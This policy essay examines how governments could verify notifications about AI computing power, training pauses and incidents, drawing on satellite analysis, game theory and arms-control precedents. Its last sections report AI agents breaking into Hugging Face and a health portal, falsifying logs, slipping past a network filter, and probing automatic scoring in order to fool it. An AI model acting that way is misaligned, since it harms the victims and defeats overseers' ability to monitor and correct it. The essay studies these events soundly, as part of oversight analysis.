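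Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is trying to conceal them, though they think concealment would be difficult at the upper end of that range. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate. The group accepts that a government might hide this much at first, but expects that a project of that size would probably be discovered later. It also argues that a project that stayed hidden would fall behind openly run projects, which would have far more chips. Alexander reports the group's calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

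That argument is about how dangerous a hidden project would be, so it does little to help a government find out whether a list of sites is complete. The 98.5% figure also assumes joint control of chip production, with auditors in the factories, which the United States and China have not agreed to. Koopmanschap and Barten's million untraced H100-equivalents are about 5% of the stock they counted, more than three times the share in Alexander's summary. Their figure is probably a better guide to what outsiders could establish today, although intelligence agencies may know more. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

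A government that searches and finds nothing should therefore say how large a site its search would have found. Suppose, using invented figures, that it starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, and that its search would find 95% of sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 60% of those with 30,000 (enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days) and 5% of those with 1,000. Finding nothing would lower the chance to about 1% if the suspected site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, 9% if it had 30,000 and 19% if it had 1,000.

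## What open-source analysts can confirm, and for whom

A government that catches a rival in a false notification may not want to explain how it knows, because doing so could expose its sources. In August 2019 Trump tweeted a spy-satellite photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and within days amateur satellite trackers worked out which satellite took it and roughly how sharp its pictures were. Open-source analysts are researchers outside government intelligence who work from commercial images, permits, filings and other obtainable records. A government can cite their published findings and keep its own sources secret. A third country without spy satellites can buy the same commercial images and judge for itself.

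### Seismometers in Kazakhstan and silos in Gansu

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration argued that nobody could reliably check a complete ban on nuclear tests, because small underground explosions might go unnoticed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set out to test this claim. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers, which record ground vibrations, near both countries' test sites. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site.

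The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so at first the team recorded only earthquakes and background noise. In 1987 it also recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. The ground was very quiet and carried high-frequency vibrations well, so stations like these could detect much smaller tests than sceptics had assumed. The data also supported seismologists who thought Washington had overestimated the size of earlier Soviet tests. But the host controlled the stations. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had them switched off during its explosions.

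In the second precedent, the analysts did not need a host country's cooperation. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California reported about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in China's Gansu province. Eveleth had searched satellite images from the American company Planet Labs for domes like those that Chinese builders had put over silos at a known training site. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field, near Hami in Xinjiang, with room for about 110 more silos.

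US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, and it did not have to release a picture of its own. Some Chinese commentators suggested that Yumen was a wind farm, but anyone with access to the images could compare the domes with those at the training site. The images could not show how many silos would ever hold a missile. The silos stood in a regular grid in open desert, where they were easier to pick out than a data centre on an industrial estate, but the discovery still came more than a year after work at Yumen began.

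### Who does this work now

Epoch AI is a non-profit, and SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm that follows chips and data centres. Policy institutes such as the Federation of American Scientists and CNAS publish occasional studies, and journalists visit sites and talk to insiders. In China, companies such as MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, publish annotated satellite images of American forces. They could use the same tools to count cooling towers at data centres in Tennessee.

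| Group | Access and method | What it publishes | Can outsiders repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Purchased satellite images, permits, company statements | Estimates, sources and method, free to reuse | Mostly, if they buy the images |
| SemiAnalysis | Satellite images and its own industry data | Some conclusions; it sells the full data-centre model to companies | Hardly, without paying |
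| Policy institutes | Public images, trade and court records | Full studies of a few cases | Usually |
| Journalists | Site visits, documents, unnamed insiders | Articles | Visits yes, unnamed insiders no |
| MizarVision | Chinese and apparently Western images, ship and aircraft signals, AI that labels objects | Annotated images, without sources | Only with another image of the same place |

The difference between the first two rows matters in a dispute. SemiAnalysis reports that its data show Huawei shipping 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. A government could quote those figures, but another government that doubted them could not recalculate them.

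MizarVision became widely known during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. According to an opinion article in Asia Times, it posted images identifying F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base two days before the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that some of MizarVision's pictures appear to come from Airbus and from Vantor, an American satellite company. Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, believes MizarVision buys many images from China's Jilin satellites.

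Some of the company's claims are hard to believe. It says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but analysts told the Inquirer that the operation caught Beijing off guard.

### How much Epoch covers, and what it has found in China

Epoch AI started its public database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or roughly 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 6 November the estimate was 45%. The 90% range for the share of the world's AI computing that Epoch has located is 30% to 78%. The latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power.

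Coverage is very uneven. Five American states contain 37 of the 99 sites. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a website that charts Epoch's data, found only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributed this to what open sources can verify. Ulanqab, a single city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026), though some may be little more than signed contracts.

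American local governments often put permits online, whereas Tom's Hardware has noted that Chinese companies tend not to disclose the details of their AI clusters. Foreign reporters can still get close to Chinese sites. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes workers leaving a group of data-centre construction sites in Ulanqab for lunch. But China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents and data related to national security, which makes detailed research on the ground risky. As a result, Beijing can check an American notification with free American research much more easily than Washington can check a Chinese one.

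Still, Epoch has established a good deal about a few Chinese sites from images alone. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan can leave coloured fringes in the picture. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Epoch used these fringes to judge that the first building was working in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but not above those of a newer building, which still had a crane over it. By May the newer building had cars parked outside and coloured fringes on its fans, so Epoch counted it as operational. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* now puts the whole site at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

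Snow provided similar evidence at Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. In an image from December 2025, some chillers had snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* concludes that those chillers were off and the others were running.

The number of chips at Zhangbei is much less certain. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but its page of 14 July gives 32,000. Neither page explains the change. For the July figure, Epoch assumed the site uses Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia made slower to comply with American export rules. Dividing the site's 169 MW by the June figure gives 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, about what real H100s would need, so Epoch probably assumed faster chips at first. The newest image of the site was six months old in June and was still the newest in July,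 so the same images supported both totals.

Epoch estimated when four buildings at the VNET site in Ulanqab opened by adding three months to the date construction ended. It labels its identification of ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips inside "speculative". Quoting only the headline figures leaves out these caveats.

Publishing data helps outsiders find mistakes in it, while customers of a private model can check only what the seller shows them. For example, Epoch's June table contains a site called "TEST for cooling quantities", with the same dates and figures as Google's site in Omaha. Anyone who added up the table would count Omaha twice, but a reader could notice the duplicate.

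### Two articles, one source

Analysts who can't see inside a building often rely on what its owner has said. For xAI's Colossus 2, 404 Media quotes Epoch's estimate that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating, which relied partly on earlier tweets by xAI's owner, Elon Musk. If the American government asked xAI for a number and notified China of the same 110,000, Chinese analysts who confirmed it with Epoch's estimate might only be checking what xAI said against what Musk had tweeted.

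A Chinese notification could run into the same problem. Epoch expects Building 2 at Horinger to be working by 22 December 2026. It added three months to the date of a completion filing that the local government announced in September, although images from August also showed little work left. If Beijing then announced that the building had opened in December, the two dates would agree partly because both relied on information from Chinese authorities.

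Most of the figures in a permit also come from the applicant. Permits are usually better evidence than a tweet, because a company can be penalised for a false application, but they describe only what it plans to build. Epoch warns that plans become outdated and that backup generators sometimes cover much less than a site's full load.

Now imagine that two newspapers report the opening of the invented 130 MW site, and both quote the same press release. Assume that the operator would issue such a release 90% of the time if the site had opened and 30% of the time if it had not, because companies sometimes announce things early, as Khazna apparently did at Ajman. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which raises a 50% probability to 75%. An analyst who treated the articles as independent would multiply by 3 twice:

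1 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

But the second newspaper would have printed the release whether or not it was true. Once the analyst has seen the first article, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate should stay at 75%. A reporter who drove to the site and found it running would add evidence, because the reporter could also have found it shut.

It is often harder to see that two reports share a source. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to build in Ulanqab. TechNode (2026) adds that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, initially for answering users and not for training. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, which cites unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.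 The Next Web said that nobody had disclosed the size of the order, so the two may have used different Bloomberg articles. Even if they did, an outsider can't tell whether Bloomberg spoke to new people for the later one.

Epoch's own datasets overlap in the same way, as the Colossus ownership figures showed. Epoch says it uses only the independent parts of its ownership data when it estimates the chips at a site.

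### When companies withhold the images

During the Iran war Planet Labs delayed its images of the region, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, and expected to do so until the war ended, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the American government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. In its email, quoted in The Free Press Journal, Planet described the request as voluntary.

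News organisations said a satellite company's decision to stop distributing images could badly hamper their coverage of the Iran war, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Other images stayed available. The European Sentinel satellites supplied the picture above TheWrap's article, which shows smoke over a port on the Gulf of Oman, and MizarVision kept posting throughout the campaign. Asia Times points out that Washington can restrict commercial images from American companies but not from Chinese ones.

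A similar request during a crisis between the United States and China would affect images of data centres as well as air bases. Both governments would still have their own satellites, but third countries and independent researchers would have only European or Chinese images, or none, when a disputed notification mattered most. The free Sentinel images could show them a new building but not the cooling equipment beside it. They could still use images bought before the crisis, which is a good reason to photograph important sites regularly in quiet times.

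### Whom the evidence would convince

For a large site at known coordinates, open-source analysts can tell whether the building exists and how far construction has got, and often whether the cooling is running. They can also tell if its power capacity has been grossly exaggerated. They usually can't tell how many chips are inside or who uses them, and they can say almost nothing about whether a training run took place. An intelligence service might learn that from an informant or an intercepted message. After publishing their own total for China's computing power, ChinaTalk's analysts wrote that they hoped the American government secretly had a credible one.

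A government that has sent a false notification already knows it is false, so evidence against the notification mainly serves to convince everyone else. Secret sources are poorly suited to this. Allies may accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, but after the false reports of Iraqi weapons programmes in 2003, many governments would want to see that evidence, and the accused government can deny the accusation.

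Chinese officials could also question the analysts' independence. Epoch is American, and it sells custom research and advice. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of maths problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of them. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. The Federation of American Scientists study of data centres was funded by a fellowship from GovAI, a British research organisation. None of this shows that the findings are wrong.

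Washington would have even more reason to distrust MizarVision, which holds a certificate that suppliers to the Chinese military need. Fedasiuk told the Inquirer that the Chinese state can disclaim credit or blame for what such companies do, even when it directs them. A government that can disown an analyst's work can also plant a false story through that analyst, so a rival will be wary of any finding it cannot reproduce.

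Most of these objections would fail against a dated image showing an empty field where a government has announced a working data centre, because a Swiss or Brazilian analyst could order another picture of the same place. An estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents depends on Epoch's judgement about Huawei's chips, and a government that distrusts Epoch has little reason to accept it. The seismic data of 1986 had an advantage over both because scientists from the two rival countries had collected the data jointly.

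## What a notification is worth when nobody can check it

Suppose a government tells a rival that its own leading developer has paused training on its most capable models. The developer's data centres stay as hot as before, because the chips are now being used to answer customers' requests, and its purchase records don't change either. The government might also report that a new model did badly in a test of hacking skill, that the developer isn't yet using the model internally, or that no laboratory in the country has found a better training algorithm. The receiver can't check any of these claims against a photograph or a power reading, so it can rely only on the message and what it knows about the sender.

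Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such talk is still informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that doesn't suit her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

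### When honest and dishonest governments send the same message

A government that wants its rival to relax resembles the applicant who wants the well-paid job regardless. Call a government restrained if it has really paused training, and racing if it has secretly carried on. Assume that a restrained government always announces its pause, and that a racing one makes the same announcement with probability q. If the receiver's belief that the sender is restrained was r beforehand, then

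belief in restraint after the message = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × q).

| Belief before the message | After it, if q = 1 | If q = 0.6 | If q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% | 95% |

If q = 1, the message does not change the receiver's beliefs, however detailed or solemn it is. To estimate q, the receiver has to consider what a racing government would gain and risk by lying.

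With a pause, the receiver also has to decide whether to pause in return. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game in which two hunters separately choose to hunt stag or rabbits. If we read stag as pausing and rabbits as racing, a government's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 9 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 7 |

Both governments do best if both pause. But a government that intends to race also wants its rival to pause, because that raises its own payoff from 7 to 8. A government will therefore announce a pause whatever it plans to do, so the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that nobody should believe the announcement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument is strong but suspect that talking would still help the players cooperate.

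A notification would have to raise p, the chance that the rival pauses, above 87.5% to make pausing the better choice, because only then is 9p greater than 8p + 7(1 − p). A receiver that started at 50% and heard a message with q = 0.2 would reach 83%, and would still do better to race.

Interests are seldom completely opposed, though. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), two parties with identical interests can tell each other everything, but talk is useless in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that between these extremes, a speaker with a limited incentive to mislead can still convey something, but only in broad categories.

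For example, suppose a government scores its AI incidents from 0 to 100 for seriousness, with every score equally likely, and always wants its rival to believe a score 10 points below the true one. An exact figure would not be credible, because the rival would correct for the understatement and the government would then understate by more. But the government can credibly report whether the score is below or above 70. The rival takes "below 70" to mean about 35 and "above 70" to mean about 85. If the true score is 75, the government would like the rival to believe 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it honestly reports "above 70". If it wanted to understate by 25 points or more, even a choice between two messages would not be credible. An incident channel with two grades of severity may therefore convey as much honest information as one that requires a precise score.

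### What would make a lie expensive

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Governments are usually somewhere in between, because they may be caught lying.

Let G be what a racing government gains if its rival believes a false message, L what it loses if someone exposes the lie, and d the chance of exposure. Lying then pays only if

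(1 − d) × G > d × L, or d < G ÷ (G + L).

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from lying, a 25% chance of exposure is enough to deter the lie. When an event leaves no outside trace, exposure would mostly have to come from insiders. In the earlier example of a secret project with 50 people, the chance that one of them would talk within a year was about 10%, so the loss would have to be nine times the gain. Scher suggests requiring periodic statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. To lie, an organisation would then need five employees willing to sign a false statement.

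In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words credible. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledges that real leaders don't always behave this way.

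In Fearon's example, a government shows that it is willing to fight by mobilising troops. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that sacrifices can also show peaceful intentions if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) have since tested his model in laboratory experiments. Kydd discusses Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced deep troop cuts in 1988. Western governments could watch the tanks leave by satellite. A real pause in training may also be very expensive, but a rival that cannot see the pause cannot see the expense either, so a government that is still racing can claim to have paused.

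Even a visible sacrifice may not separate the two kinds of government if AI could make one of them overwhelmingly powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds sunk costs poorly suited to this, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, and so will accept the same loss. Similarly, in the formula above, if the gain from lying grows tenfold and the loss stays the same, the chance of exposure needed to deter the lie rises from 25% to 77%. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a government recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets held in escrow, though they call such schemes largely unprecedented.

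Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds that honest governments may decline to signal restraint by cutting forces or accepting limits, because doing so can leave them exposed to third countries. If restrained governments sent such a signal 30% of the time and racing ones 5%, receiving it would raise a 50% belief in restraint to 86%, but its absence would lower that belief only to 42%.

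### Admissions, dated promises and warnings

A receiver can also learn something from a message when the sender has not deliberately given anything up to make it credible. Farrell and Rabin observe that people judge a statement by asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" A government that reports the escape of one of its own models invites blame and has little obvious reason to invent the story. Assume it would send such a report 40% of the time if the escape had happened and 2% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which would raise a receiver's probability that the escape happened from 20% to 83%.

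An admission can still benefit the government that makes it. A government might admit to a small accident to draw attention away from a larger one, or exaggerate a danger so that its rival slows down. In an AI race, admitting that a model is alarmingly good at hacking is also a way to show off how capable it is.

A dated promise gives critics something to quote if the truth comes out later. But Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk, and notifications between governments are often confidential, so voters may never learn that their leaders broke a promise. Public promises may not help much more. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found such punishment could make assurances credible. The leaders who made the promise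 may also have left office by the time anyone exposes the breach.

A warning can be useful even if the recipient doesn't believe it. If a government alerts its rival that a runaway AI agent is attacking hospital networks, and gives the network addresses involved, the rival can search its own records for them. If the search costs $1 million and ignoring a true warning would cost $200 million, the search is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.5% chance of being true.

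The same message might include a claim about intent. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks using AI. A government behind a deliberate attack would also want its rival to think the attack was an accident, so the rival can't rely on the word "accident" in the warning even when the addresses are correct.

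Both sides must also want to exchange warnings. Daley argues that this is most plausible when neither country expects a lead in AI to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent and decisive would lose by giving its rival time to react.

Routine contact gives officials someone to ask when a message is unclear. Triolo told VOA that a notification channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Patell and Guest think sustained contact gives noisy but real evidence about intentions, and can show a government whether its rival believes its assurances. The value of this contact depends on what the person at the other end knows and may disclose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies' incentives may differ from those of their governments, which may limit what the companies tell officials.

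### The biological weapons declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They expanded these declarations in 1991, and the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992) from that year's conference covers them in an annex. For decades most members sent no declaration, so a missing one was hardly suspicious.

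Throughout this period the Soviet Union had a large secret weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, puts it at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a military testing site. Some of the facilities belonged to the defence, agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A declaration could therefore accurately describe a Biopreparat laboratory's building and safety equipment but leave out the laboratory's purpose.

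The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and also declared that it complied. As the sceptical argument predicts, the restrained government and the cheating one made the same declaration, and neither gained much trust from it. According to UK Parliament's *Chemical and biological weapons*, when a member of parliament asked about Soviet weapons in March 1990, the minister Archie Hamilton replied that the Soviet Union "has stated it is in compliance". He did not endorse the statement, and a defector had already told British intelligence it was false. On the Soviet side, Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991.

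Contact between officials didn't expose the programme either. In May 1990 the American and British governments formally complained to Moscow, and Alibekov took the draft reply to the Soviet foreign ministry. By one account, the deputy minister Viktor Karpov told Alibekov he knew none of it was true, but diplomats still passed it on in answer to foreign questions.

The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reports that in September 1992 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that banned work on germ weapons had gone on from 1946 until March 1992, when the president ended it by decree. Russian officials had previously denied the accusations. The admission was believable because it was damaging, but a government still doing the work would also claim to have stopped. Russia offered better evidence than a statement by inviting American and British officials to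 tour one facility immediately, though the Los Angeles Times (1992) reports that the officials asked for time to prepare.

The dated Soviet denials were now plainly false, but the state that had made them no longer existed, and its successor could blame it. The threat of later embarrassment had not stopped the programme. One notorious case can't show how often such declarations are false, but it does show that a government can run a large programme for many years while formally denying it.

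### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, and that Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI afterwards announced two pauses in training. Neither announcement was a notification between governments, but the American government could have repeated either one to China.

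On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, and reported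 that OpenAI would resume training only once the company was confident in additional safeguards.

Outsiders could confirm much of what went wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. For the September incident, the operator of the outside chatbot might have a record of the query.

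The pauses are much harder to confirm. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI could have seen a change in how it used them, but the public accounts of both pauses rely on OpenAI's word. Satellite images could not have shown whether the chips were being used for training or other work. An outside evaluator stationed in the company could have checked its records of training jobs.

The September wording would also make a breach hard to prove. "With tool-use" might apply to training, evaluation and inference, or only to inference. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have continued any training that involved no tools. "Most capable models" doesn't specify which models. Customers might have noticed if tools had disappeared from a public product, but they couldn't have seen a pause that affected only internal models.

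OpenAI was under pressure to show that it had its agents under control, so it had some reason to announce a pause whether or not it made one. But a false announcement would have been risky, because many employees could have contradicted it. Suppose an analyst chose q = 0.2 for these reasons and had thought a real pause as likely as not. That analyst would now put the probability of a real pause at 83%. An analyst in Beijing who started from the same even odds, but suspected that American companies protect one another's secrets or that their staff would stay silent, might choose 0.6 and reach only 62.5%. Neither would have an outside measurement to show whose q was right.

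## Confirmation after the event

Evidence about OpenAI's two pauses could still emerge. An engineer who kept a run going that August might say so after leaving the company, or a court might order OpenAI to hand over its records of training jobs. A message that nobody can check when it arrives can become checkable a year later, and a government that is thinking of lying has to allow for that.

The evidence that can confirm a notification depends on what it claims. If a government says its best model is poor at hacking and the developer later releases the model, anyone can give it a hacking test. Published weights, the numbers that make up a model, are better evidence because outsiders can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't change anything between tests. A technical report may give the chip-hours and the amount of text used in training, but readers have to take the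 developer's word for them. For accidents, the evidence usually comes from a victim, a leak or an investigator with access to the developer's logs.

### DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours

In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the final training at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The first stage, learning to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Adapting the model to longer documents took 119,000, and the last stage, which included reinforcement learning, took 5,000. According to SemiAnalysis, the H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower links between chips.

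At 1.3 kW per chip, DeepSeek's cluster would have drawn less than 3 MW, too little for a satellite search to identify it. Outsiders therefore had to start from DeepSeek's own figures and check whether they were consistent with each other.

Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are the numbers the model uses to process any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is

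6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Dividing by the reported chip time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

That is a third of the chip's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴, an ordinary result for a large run. The 8-bit peak is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and it gives a lower share. Epoch AI got about 23% by assuming that DeepSeek had the slower of two versions of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) later reported that DeepSeek uses the faster version. If V3's cluster had the same chips, the share was about 17%. This is still plausible, since Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% in its cost estimates.

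The check could have caught a crude lie, such as a claim of 400,000 chip-hours, which would have required each chip to run faster than its peak 8-bit speed. But it relies on the number of training tokens, which only DeepSeek knows. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but not the tokens used to train them. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours as it reported, the average speed would have come out the same.

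Some people doubted the total because V3 seemed too good to have been trained with so little computing. Meta had used about twice as much to train Llama 3 70B, which did markedly worse in tests. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better algorithms, since its design has important features that Llama 3 lacks.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek also calculated that the chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. But in the excitement over R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, many people mistook the figure for the whole cost of developing a frontier model.

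SemiAnalysis responded that it believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with the investment fund High-Flyer, and had ordered many of the slower H20s. It estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported the fleet as 50,000 chips and presented the estimate as evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had trained its models for far less money than its rivals.

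The two sets of figures don't contradict each other. A company with 20,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one run, and renting those for two months costs much less than buying all its servers. The H100s raised a separate question, because heise online's *DeepSeek* pointed out that American export rules banned their sale to China. The calculation above can't answer that question, since the result would be the same whether the company owned 2,048 chips or 50,000.

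DeepSeek researchers later wrote in the journal Nature that training R1 had cost $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. That figure covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. In a supplement, the company acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them for early experiments. So the critics were right that DeepSeek had more hardware than the V3 cluster, but the admission doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's numbers or show whether the company had H100s.

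TechSpot also reports that R1's training took 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the $294,000 must include other work or be based on a much higher rental price. A receiver who had only the press report could not tell which.

If China had notified the United States of V3's training with these figures, American analysts could by now call the run plausible, but they still couldn't work out from the notification how much computing power the company had. Under a rule like the EU's, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, China would not have had to send the notification.

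### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several American developers broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. The dates below are local, and the Medicare breach dates are a day later than in some American accounts.

| Victim and developer | Event | Discovery | Private notice to the victim | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Peak of the attack, 11–13 July | By Hugging Face that week; OpenAI found its own role on 20 July | By 21 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July, outside investigation on 26 August |
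| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Testing firm Irregular alerted Google in late July | Yes, on an undisclosed date | 18 September, after press enquiries |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | During earlier tests | By Anthropic in late July | 27 July | 30 July |

Hugging Face was the only victim in the table known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company did not yet know which model the agents used, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

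OpenAI itself did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. If Washington had asked the company on 17 July and then told Beijing that no OpenAI model was involved, the notification would have been sincere but false. OpenAI had also missed several warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

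The first public explanation of the attack also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken in to get the answers to a hacking test. It then gave two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, six days on its premises. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

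OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's own report for the earlier warning signs and OpenAI's response afterwards. Hugging Face's separate account of what happened on its servers is especially valuable because the agents had falsified logs. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. An inquiry that also traced the behaviour to its causes in training could take weeks or months.

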